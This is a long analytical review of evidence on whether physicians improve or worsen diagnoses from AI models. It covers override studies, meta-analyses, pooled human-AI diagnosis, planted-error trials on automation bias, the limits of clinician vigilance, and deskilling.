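CORA's error rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. The researchers used only questions for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient, fewer than half of the 4,855 they had collected. The questions also came from public exam collections that may have been in Llama-4's training data. In a clinic, where nobody filters the questions, CORA would probably be wrong more often, and physicians' overrides would do less harm or might even help.

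On 219 decisions in this study, either the physician or the model, CORA, was right, but not both. CORA was right on 171 of these and the physician on 48, so a physician with nothing else to go on should have accepted CORA's answer whenever they disagreed. Someone who could always tell which of them to believe would have been right on 692 decisions, or 94 percent. The physicians were sometimes right when CORA was wrong, but they could not reliably identify those cases.

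### Not all errors do the same harm

The physicians' overrides lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, but they could still benefit patients. The physicians changed 67 correct answers to wrong ones and 31 wrong answers to correct ones, a ratio of about 2.2 to 1. Patients do better with the overrides if the average correction prevents more than about 2.2 times the harm that the average new error causes.

Suppose, as an invented example, that missing a melanoma does 20 units of harm and mislabelling a rash does one. Suppose also that three of the 31 rescues were melanomas that CORA took for harmless moles, and that every other error was a mislabelled rash. The rescues would then avert 60 + 28 = 88 units of harm, and the 67 spoiled answers would cause 67. If the three melanomas were among the spoiled answers instead, the overrides would avert 31 units and cause 60 + 64 = 124.

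The required ratio also grows as models improve. If a model is wrong 2 percent of the time and the rescue and spoiling rates stay the same, an average rescue would have to avert about 15 times the harm that a spoiled answer causes. That could be true for a physician who steps in only to prevent a lethal error, but it seems unlikely for ordinary disagreements.

Multiple-choice questions can't settle whether physicians' overrides prevent more harm than they cause. Every wrong answer counts the same, and many questions involve no patient whose outcome anyone could follow. One question in the study is about distinguishing two forms of rosacea, where a mistake would usually do little harm. The mix of cases in exam questions also differs from the mix in a clinic, so even a careful estimate of the harm from each wrong answer would not give the average for real patients.

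The format also kept physicians from doing what they normally do when they are unsure. If a dermatologist thinks a mole is harmless but the model suspects melanoma, she can take a biopsy, which leaves a small scar and shows which of them is right. In the study she could only choose an answer. The 67 spoiled answers may therefore overstate the harm physicians do in practice when they reject a right answer. Biopsies could also limit the harm from some of the model's errors.

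### Citations made physicians trust right and wrong answers alike

Citations ought to help physicians decide which answers to reject. To examine this, Chanda and colleagues divided the decisions by whether the physician thought at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer.

Seeing a passage that appeared to support CORA's answer made physicians more likely to accept good advice but less likely to resist bad advice. When CORA was right and they had been wrong, they accepted its answer in 93 of 121 cases (77 percent) with apparent support and 17 of 50 (34 percent) without it. When CORA was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases (35 percent) with apparent support and 23 of 25 (92 percent) without it.

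The researchers rightly present the fall in resistance as a safety risk. A cited passage can discuss the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. For example, a guideline may recommend a drug for a skin condition in general, while the question concerns a pregnant patient. A physician who skims the passage sees that the names match and takes the answer as confirmed, though it would have been easier to reject without a citation.

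But the same counts show that physicians lost more correct diagnoses by rejecting CORA's right answers than by accepting its wrong ones. When they saw no supporting passage, they kept 23 right answers of their own and 33 wrong ones. CORA was wrong more often without a citation, so a missing one was a reason for caution. Even then, when only one of them was right, it was CORA 50 times and the physician 25 times, so a missing citation did not justify rejecting CORA's answer.

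Chanda and colleagues suggest testing a requirement that physicians make an explicit check before revising an answer. This might protect some of the 23 right answers that physicians gave up, but it would also hinder corrections like the 110 they made to wrong answers. The paper also proposes that the system flag a weak search, or indicate whether a passage proves the answer or merely concerns the same topic. These changes seem less likely to backfire.

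The fall in resistance is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which citations appeared to support an answer. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so being persuaded by the answer may have led them to rate the passages more favorably, rather than the reverse. The researchers told participants to judge the support separately from whether they believed the answer, and repeated this above every rating, but people can't always do this.

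### Why physicians reject right answers

The pattern also appears in nephrology, with a stronger model. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 participants, three quarters of them kidney specialists, difficult written cases to diagnose without a list of options. About half also received suggestions from GPT-5, which the researchers had fixed in advance. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the participant's top three.

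Participants without GPT-5 were right 37.2 percent of the time, and those with it 57.5 percent. GPT-5 alone was right 77.1 percent of the time. The assisted participants had given an answer before they saw the suggestions, so the researchers could track how their answers changed. In 178 cases the first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right. Participants corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong, which Bentegeac and colleagues call a failure of uptake because the participants had the right diagnosis in front of them and did not use it. Only 1 of 69 right first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

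Radiologists have behaved the same way. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a randomised study in which Rajpurkar's team gave 227 radiologists an AI model for reading chest X-rays. The model alone outperformed 78 percent of them on one standard measure, but using it did not make them more accurate on average. The researchers traced this to "automation neglect", meaning the radiologists gave the model's output less weight than it deserved.

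One possible cause is algorithm aversion, which the *JAMA* essay relies on in arguing for removing physicians. According to the summary of the essay in Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026), about 75 percent of studies on the subject have found such aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. That would make physicians poorly suited to overseeing a model that outperforms them, because the experience that qualifies them for the job would also make them more likely to dismiss the model's advice.

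The dermatology study can't show that aversion was the cause, because its physicians had never seen CORA's record and so couldn't know that it was more accurate than they were. A dermatologist with 15 years of practice has some reason to trust her own judgment over an unfamiliar program's, even if the counts later prove her wrong. She had also committed herself to an answer a minute earlier, and people often defend a view they have just stated. If physicians overrode CORA mainly because they didn't know its record, hospitals could reduce the number of spoiled answers by showing them how often the model had been right when they disagreed with it. If the cause is aversion, which persists even when people know the record, those figures would help less.

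Either way, urging physicians to accept more of the model's answers would also invite automation bias. A physician who accepts every answer does exactly as well as the model alone, because they neither overturn its correct answers nor fix its wrong ones. To do better, physicians have to become more selective about which answers they reject, rather than more or less trusting overall.

### What the meta-analyses add

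A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect. Both sides of this debate usually cite the same one, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It covers 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, and in each, researchers measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scales, the paper expresses every difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

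People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone, by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The second result varied with which was better alone. The combination outperformed people by 0.46 where they were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people the same kind of help on several tasks. The AI was right 73 percent of the time both in sorting photographs of birds and in spotting fake hotel reviews. On the birds, people were right 81 percent of the time without the AI and 90 percent with it. On the reviews, they were right 55 percent of the time without it and 69 percent with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when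 to trust their own answer, so those who knew birds could tell when the AI had made a mistake, while those who could hardly recognise a fake review had no basis for correcting it.

If this explanation is right, it is bad news for physicians working with a model that outperforms them, and the dermatology and kidney results fit it. But most of the 106 experiments did not involve patients, though Medical Economics reports that at least 20 were in medicine. The results also varied between experiments far more than chance would produce, so the average is a poor guide to what would happen with a particular model in a particular hospital. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person received the AI's advice and then made the final decision, so the analysis provides little evidence about other arrangements. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task, and their small positive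 result could easily be due to chance.

Most of these experiments also predate chatbots. The same researchers have since reviewed 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, and found much the same pattern (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.35. The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most researchers had not tested the AI by itself. Experiments in which people and AI divided the work tended to have better results, although they may also differ from the others in other ways.

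AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for this update. The authors checked a sample of 30 papers at each step, but they call this a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability, so relying on the exact figures would be unwise. The matching overall result is more persuasive because it came from a separate and almost entirely new set of studies.

Two further reviews deal only with medicine and support a weaker conclusion. In a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, Liu and colleagues found, as quoted by Physicians Practice, that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. This does not show that the physicians made the AI worse. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, the review found that teams sometimes beat both the clinicians and the AI, but less often than expected. Teams also did better when clinicians considered the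 AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

The other review, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is specifically about language models and shows how little evidence there was by mid-2025. Ten studies met its standards, and only two of them could be pooled for diagnostic or interpretive accuracy. Those two suggested that clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right as clinicians without one. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the estimate is compatible with anything from a severe loss of accuracy to a thirtyfold increase. Two studies that combined diagnosis and management in one score showed a clearer gain of 4.9 points (0.65 to 9.12). In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians with a model did not always beat it.

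The claim that adding a physician worsens the diagnoses of a model that outperforms physicians therefore depends mostly on a general pattern across many kinds of work, plus a few medical experiments that measured all three conditions. Of these experiments, Chanda's study is especially useful because it shows the individual overrides. In that study, the second premise of the argument for removal clearly holds for physicians answering exam questions about skin disease with a model they had never used and whose record they did not know.

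### The broken leg

Psychologists were arguing about overrides long before language models existed. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and found that the formulas usually did as well or better. He also described a case in which anyone should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, based on factors such as his age and habits. Then you learn that he has just broken his leg. This fact outweighs everything in the formula, which doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare to have shown up in its data.

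The example is persuasive because the fact is certain, the formula omits it, and its effect on the outcome is obvious. Most reasons for overriding a prediction are much weaker. For example, a clinician may feel that a patient is more disturbed than the test scores indicate, but that impression is harder to verify, and the scores may already reflect what the clinician noticed.

In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed studies, mostly in psychology and psychiatry, that compared clinicians with formulas. They concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula do so too often, and wrongly change more conclusions than they rightly change. Chanda's 31 rescues and 67 spoiled answers follow the same pattern. Dawes and his colleagues thought clinicians might outperform the formula if they overrode it more sparingly, but noted that nobody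 had yet studied this properly.

Unlike Meehl's formulas, which ignore a broken leg because they have no variable for it, a language model can take account of almost any fact that someone writes down. A physician who knows something relevant can therefore often tell the model and ask again instead of overruling it. The remaining exceptions are facts that nobody has entered or that are hard to put into words, such as the look of a patient who is much sicker than his blood results suggest.

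Chanda's physicians could not have had such facts, because they read the same question as CORA. Every override was therefore a different judgement of the same information, the kind Dawes, Faust and Meehl had most reason to distrust. A physician is in a better position if she has examined the patient and just seen blood thinners in his bag, and then reads in the model's summary that he takes no medicines. Her overrides could have a much higher rescue rate than one in three, but assuming so would be rash, because Dawes, Faust and Meehl also found that giving clinicians information the formula lacked often did nothing to close the gap.

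## Combining independent diagnoses from physicians and models

In the dermatology study, each physician had to decide whether to believe CORA, and often chose wrongly. A hospital could instead collect the physician's and the model's diagnoses separately and combine them by a fixed rule, so physicians wouldn't need to recognise the model's mistakes. If the physician and the model make mistakes on different cases, the combination can be more accurate than either, even when the physician is less accurate than the model. This is the best statistical argument for keeping a less accurate physician in diagnosis.

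### Pooling lists of diagnoses

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on 2,133 vignettes from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals post cases for others to solve. An editorial board of licensed professionals vets each case and its solution. Users enter one diagnosis or a ranked list before they see the solution. The researchers took 40,762 such answers from physicians, most of them residents. They gave the same vignettes to five language models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B) and asked each to rank its five most likely diagnoses.

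To combine the lists, the researchers first had to work out which answers meant the same thing, since one physician may write "heart attack" and another "myocardial infarction". Their software translated every answer into a code from SNOMED CT, a standard dictionary of medical terms. About four in five answers matched an entry exactly after the software tidied up the wording. It matched the rest to the entry closest in meaning.

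Each diagnosis then received points from every list that included it. First place was worth one point, second place a half, third place a third, and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight for the physician or model that produced the list. They set the weights on a fifth of the cases and measured accuracy on the rest. A correct diagnosis raised a participant's weight, and raised it more if the others were wrong. All physicians shared one weight, because many had solved only a few cases.

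In a hypothetical example, a physician with a weight of 1 lists pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) first and a heart attack second. A model with a weight of 1.5 lists a clot in the lung, then pericarditis, then a heart attack. Dividing each weight by the diagnosis's rank gives pericarditis 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 points, the clot 1.5 and the heart attack 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The pooled diagnosis is pericarditis, even though the model has more weight and ranked it second. If the model had not listed pericarditis, that diagnosis would have scored only 1 point and the clot would have ranked first.

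Four of the five models beat the average physician, and the five models combined did better than 85 percent of physicians. Adding a single physician's list of diagnoses still improved every model's results. Mixed groups also did better than groups of only models or only physicians.

The article graphs these gains without giving the figures, but its other numbers put an upper limit on them. The best model left the right diagnosis off its list in 34 percent of cases. Individual physicians named the right diagnosis in 30 to 38 percent of the cases a model missed, depending on which of the five models it was. A perfect merger of one physician's list with the best model's could therefore add only about 10 to 13 percentage points, and a real one would add less.

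Adding more models is a cheaper alternative. The study's preprint, *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2024), reports that Claude 3 Opus, the best single model, listed the right diagnosis in 65.0 percent of cases, and all five models together listed it in 71.8 percent. Groups of five physicians listed it in about 78 percent of a slightly smaller set of cases. The extra models made no real difference to how often the right diagnosis was ranked first (48.7 percent for Claude alone, 48.2 percent for all five).

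Physicians could add something to a model's diagnosis that a second model couldn't, because physicians' wrong answers differed from the model's. SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology, contains more than 83,000 disorders, and when a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom chose the same one. A diagnosis that both named was therefore more likely to be right. Two models chose the same wrong diagnosis more often than a physician and a model did.

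The gains would probably be smaller in a clinic. The platform's editors favour instructive cases, which may leave out both the rarest and the most ordinary ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard their improvement as an upper bound. The 2025 article also used the same five models as the 2024 preprint, and current models are far stronger. Since physicians helped the best model least, it is unclear from these results whether a physician would improve a leading model today.

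### Measuring error overlap

Physicians and models made different errors in Zöller's study, but their errors were not independent. A physician listed the right diagnosis in 51 percent of all cases, but in only 30 to 38 percent of the cases a model missed. These figures imply that a physician and a model both missed the diagnosis about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

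Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that each hospital measure this overlap on its own cases before adopting a model. Physicians would record their diagnoses before seeing the model's. The hospital would run a fixed version of the model on the same information, score both against a reference standard chosen in advance, and sort the cases into four groups. The paper gives an invented example with 1,000 cases:

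| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| Physician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The physician is wrong in 9.5 percent of cases and the model in 7.5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 percent of cases (0.095 × 0.075). Both are actually wrong in 1.5 percent, which is 2.1 times as many.

Each group of cases has a different bearing on whether to remove the physician:

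- **Both right (84.5 percent).** The physician's opinion doesn't change the diagnosis.
- **Only the physician wrong (8.0 percent).** Removing the physician does no harm here, and it prevents a physician with the final say from spoiling the model's answer.
- **Only the model wrong (6.0 percent).** These are the most cases a physician could rescue, and removal gives up all of them.
- **Both wrong (1.5 percent).** Neither of them has the answer, so choosing between them can't help. A further test or another specialist might.

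The model alone would be right in 92.5 percent of cases, and someone who always chose correctly between the model's diagnosis and the physician's would be right in 98.5 percent. A hospital's method of combining the diagnoses determines how much of that six-point difference it could gain.

Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the level expected by chance, with a stricter limit for cases where a mistake could do serious harm. That ratio is a poor guide to whether physicians are worth keeping. Shared errors in the example far exceed the limit, yet the physician is right in four out of five cases that the model gets wrong. The number of errors that only the model makes matters more, because it limits how much a physician can add.

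The dermatology study gives real counts of the same kind. Before the physicians saw CORA's answers, only the physicians were wrong in 23.2 percent of decisions and only CORA in 6.5 percent. Both were wrong in 6.0 percent, 1.6 times the 3.7 percent expected if their errors were independent. The physicians were right in about half of the decisions CORA got wrong. However, these were exam questions, and Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a breakdown for its own cases.

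Such an audit would take a lot of work, because it would need many cases and someone would have to establish the correct diagnosis in each one. At the error rates in the example, a physician and model with independent errors would pass the 1.2 test in only 3 percent of audits with 1,000 cases, because they would share so few errors that the estimate would be very imprecise. With 20,000 cases, they would pass 60 percent of the time.

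Two diagnosticians are likely to make some of the same errors, however different they are, because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues compare this with a 1986 software experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In breast screening, tumours that radiologists find difficult also tend to be difficult for AI.

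People on a panel also tend to make the same errors, which limits the benefit of voting. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people working without AI were right 67.8 percent of the time individually and 70.5 percent by majority vote. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right 75.6 percent of the time.

### Why independence is fragile

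If a physician sees the model's answer first, her opinion is no longer independent. She may adopt a wrong answer that she would otherwise have avoided, so that both she and the model are wrong where only the model would have been. This happened 17 times in the dermatology study. An audit of unaided physicians would therefore overstate how many of the model's errors they catch when they use it. For this reason, Amoei and colleagues recommend a second audit in which physicians use the model.

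Models can also lose their independence by following physicians. If a note says "probably reflux", those words can influence the model's answer. In one trial, the model repeated a physician's whole list of diagnoses much more often when it answered after the physician. A model that reads existing hospital records, as o1 did in the emergency department study, has the same problem.

Physicians and models can come to share more errors even when neither sees the other's diagnosis. Models learn from text that people wrote, and may pick up the shortcuts that mislead physicians. An update can raise a model's average accuracy while leaving it wrong mainly on cases that physicians also get wrong. Amoei and colleagues call this "complementarity drift" and want hospitals to repeat the audit after every important update.

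*Tool and Trainer?* offers some evidence in the other direction. People who had AI help during the task made errors that were less alike than those of people without it, and pooling their answers helped more. But the study used a predictive AI instead of a language model, and this measure only compares people with one another, so it doesn't show that their errors stayed independent of the AI's.

### Who settles a disagreement

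Zöller's scoring rule always produces a ranking, but a simple vote between one physician and one model ends in a tie whenever they disagree. Giving more weight to the more accurate of the two, here the model, breaks the tie, but then the physician's diagnosis has no effect. For both diagnoses to count, the vote needs more information, such as how confident each of them is or a third opinion.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, study a procedure in which a human and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second human who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this procedure with over 41,000 existing human judgements from ten datasets, four of them on diagnosing skin cancer or spotting lesions during a colonoscopy. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving one person the AI's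 advice, by 4.45 points overall.

Most of the improvement came from accepting more of the AI's right answers. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71 percent of the time, while people who received its advice switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time. But tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for people who had reached the right answer themselves before seeing its advice. Since the AI was right in 77 percent of cases, the gains outweighed the losses.

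Beating advice is easier than beating the AI alone, and this procedure doesn't always manage the second. It departs from the AI's answer only when both humans disagree with it. For a question with two possible answers and independent errors, the comparison follows from the formula in the paper. Let *p* be each physician's accuracy and *a* the model's. The two physicians improve on the model only if

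*p*² / (1 − *p*)² > *a* / (1 − *a*).

A physician who is right 75 percent of the time has odds of 3 to 1 of being right. Squaring those odds gives 9 to 1, or 90 percent, so two such physicians can improve on any model that is right less than 90 percent of the time. The physicians in the dermatology study were right 70.8 percent of the time, which gives a limit of about 85 percent. CORA's accuracy of 87.5 percent is above that limit, but the calculation is only approximate for this study because its questions had more than two options.

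Overlap makes the condition harder to meet. *The hybrid confirmation tree*, an earlier paper by Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), found that the procedure is most likely to beat both the humans and the machine when their accuracies are similar and their decisions are not too closely correlated. If the machine is better and everyone tends to make the same decisions, the machine does best alone. Pooling is therefore least useful when the model is far more accurate than physicians, which is what the argument for removing them assumes.

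It also saves no labour. A physician must still diagnose every case, and in Berger's datasets the procedure needed a second person in roughly 20 to 49 percent of cases. It required 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgements than a three-person vote in the earlier paper's datasets, but still more than one physician per patient on average. A hospital short of physicians would find it easier to let the model work alone.

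The extra opinion might not have to come from a fully trained physician. Zöller and colleagues found that groups that combined medical students with models could outperform individual physicians and even groups of physicians. Students cost less, but they would still have to work through each case.

### An opinion without a veto

These studies support including a physician's independent diagnosis in a calculation, where it may or may not change the result. This is different from letting the physician veto the result. A physician who sometimes has knowledge the model lacks can be worth consulting, even if they are a poor judge of when to overrule the model.

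Berger's procedure is a compromise between the two. One physician can't overrule the AI, but two who independently disagree with it can. Zöller and colleagues suggest testing whether the pooled list would help the physician responsible for the patient, who would make the final diagnosis. Giving that physician the final decision would restore the veto, so the physician could again reject correct diagnoses.

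In the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, Stefan Herzog, one of Zöller's co-authors, says of the findings, "It's not about replacing humans with machines." The findings are a good reason to keep including physicians' diagnoses in the combined result, but the study did not test whether a physician should make the final decision.

The third premise of the argument for removal was that physicians' independent opinions cannot improve on a model's diagnoses, however the two are combined. That is false for written cases and the models of early 2024. It could still be true for a current model if the model makes very few errors that physicians avoid, or if no practical rule can identify those errors.

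## Whether physicians catch a model's mistakes: a trial with deliberately wrong advice

Pooling diagnoses by a fixed rule means physicians don't have to recognise a model's mistakes, but regulators mostly rely on physicians to catch them. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use. Toro-Tobon and colleagues consider this safeguard flawed because it assumes that busy clinicians can reliably find and correct errors in systems whose workings they can't see.

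The errors a model makes on its own give researchers few chances to test that assumption. In the dermatology study, physicians who had been right at first saw a wrong answer from CORA only 48 times. To get more such cases, researchers usually have to plant errors.

### Planted errors in GPT-4o's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 44 registered physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, read a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4o for each case.

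The researchers offered half of the participants, chosen at random, GPT-4o's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, they put errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, called for "subtle yet clinically significant" errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. The vignettes came in random order so that participants couldn't spot a pattern. Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing who had received the altered advice.

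| Outcome | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six | Adjusted loss, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Final diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 (10.0 to 26.6) |

The 14-point loss is in the reasoning score, the trial's main outcome. The registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes a scoring form much like the one in Goh's trial, where the final diagnosis earns only some of the points. The 18-point loss is in the final diagnosis alone, which is closer to what a patient would care about. Before statistical adjustment, the losses were 11.6 points for reasoning and 14.4 for the final diagnosis, so a loss of "14 points" could mean either the adjusted reasoning result or the unadjusted diagnosis result.

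### How much of the loss is automation bias

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had unchanged advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the physicians with altered advice scored about 62 percent on the final diagnosis in the other three, 29 points below the comparison group.

Some physicians in the trial may never have read the wrong advice. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for physicians. Among those who did read the errors, the loss was probably larger than the average.

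The comparison group also complicates the result, because it had good advice and nobody in the trial worked without AI. A physician who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have lacked the help that the comparison group got on those cases. The gap between the groups therefore combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. In Goh's trial, access to GPT-4 raised the reasoning score by only about two points, which suggests that the lost help was the smaller part of the gap. But those physicians had no training and wrote their own prompts, so the same may not hold here.

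Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects physicians' reasoning, points out that every participant had taken the course. The trial therefore doesn't show that training is useless, since untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or 30. It does show that after 20 hours of instruction, some of it about this danger, physicians were still vulnerable to errors they were supposed to be able to find.

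An error rate of one in two is also far higher than physicians would see with a useful model. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports a 2026 trial in which the errors were the AI's own. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings by pathologists who used it, and the researchers counted harm from adopting a wrong answer in only 12. However, a pathologist can check the AI's answer against the slide, whereas a physician reading a vignette has only the text.

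Results have been worse in ordinary practice, even with simple software. In a study that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted an electrocardiograph's false reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10 percent of cases, the error led to unnecessary drugs to control the heart rhythm or prevent clots.

### Experience helps, but not enough

More experienced radiologists resist wrong advice better, though many still follow it. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms rated correctly dropped from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced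 ones.

That experiment compares right advice with wrong advice, so it has the same problem as Qazi's. Another study in Sánchez's review compares ten breast-screening readers' work with AI prompts to their own unaided work, using 60 cases. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 percent unaided and 39 percent with the AI. They apparently took the lack of a prompt as a sign that there was no cancer.

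Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians would notice that an AI was malfunctioning. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, judged whether recorded heart sounds were normal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in testing, but during the experiment its accuracy fell from 90 percent in the first ten recordings to 60, 50 and finally zero percent.

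As the AI became less reliable, participants' accuracy fell from 81 to 58 percent. At first they did worse than the AI, and later they did worse than people judging the same sounds without its advice. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly, even though the pictures shown with the last ten recordings didn't match the sounds.

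Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. This is a popular remedy for automation bias, but it didn't help, and in the last block these participants did worse than the others (52 against 65 percent). They became less confident in their first answers as the experiment went on, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI.

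The evidence on who should answer first is mixed. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its suggestion first. In the nephrology trial, participants also answered first, and they almost never gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion. Kidney specialists can give reasons for a diagnosis, while a listener unsure about a faint murmur has less reason to keep their first answer.

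### Why vigilance fails as errors become rare

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that people are too prone to error for their vigilance to make AI safe. They want designers to build systems that support vigilance, because asking clinicians to be careful won't make them vigilant. Their argument gets stronger as models improve, because reviewers have fewer mistakes to find.

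Suppose a physician reviews 100 of a model's diagnoses a week and needs three minutes to check each one:

| Model's error rate | Correct outputs read per error | Errors met per week | Checking time per error | Chance of 50 correct outputs in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 30 minutes | 0.5% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 5 hours | 61% |

The times are correct only if she catches every error. If she catches half, she spends ten hours on each error she finds in the better model's work.

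She also learns what the model's mistakes look like each time she recognises one. With the better model she gets a tenth as much practice, and she may never hear about the errors she missed. People tend to monitor reliable systems poorly, which AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, calls "automation complacency". A physician who relaxes after hundreds of correct answers is being reasonable, but the next answer may still be wrong.

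A language model's wrong answers also look much like its right ones, with the same ranked list, the same confident tone and reasons drawn from the patient's findings. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. It also cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

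Checking a diagnosis can take as much thought as making one. A radiologist can look at the spot an AI has marked, but a physician checking a list of diagnoses has to work through the case. Hospitals often bring in AI to save that time, but AHRQ notes that clinicians may have to review less carefully to get the promised saving.

Disagreeing with the AI can also take extra work. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule harmless when an AI flags it as probable cancer. If she overrides the AI, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and risk liability for a late diagnosis. A biopsy is easier for her to defend, even if the patient doesn't need one.

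Poor vigilance doesn't necessarily leave patients worse off. A model that is wrong 1 percent of the time, without useful review, produces as many errors as a model that is wrong 10 percent of the time with a reviewer who catches nine in ten errors without introducing any. None of these experiments found a reviewer nearly that good. The danger is greater when a good system suddenly starts failing, because physicians have by then stopped looking for errors.

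A system can also perform badly for years without its users realising it. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw one alert at a time, so they could not calculate either figure. Schlicker and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals and developers share responsibility for detecting such failures.

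### Deskilling: one measured loss

A reviewer also needs the skill to recognise a wrong diagnosis, and may lose it by leaving diagnosis to the model. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of quality is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI that points out suspicious growths. The 19 physicians were all experienced. According to Sánchez, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 percent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent). The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. At the earlier rate, they would have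 found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

The researchers didn't assign some centres to adopt AI and others to wait, so something else may have changed in the same months. The later patients may have been healthier, the season may have mattered, or the centres may have reorganised their work. An analysis that adjusted for known differences still found lower odds of detection after exposure to AI (odds ratio 0.69, 95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), but it could account only for what the centres had recorded. Observing centres without AI over the same six months would have shown how much detection rates change anyway.

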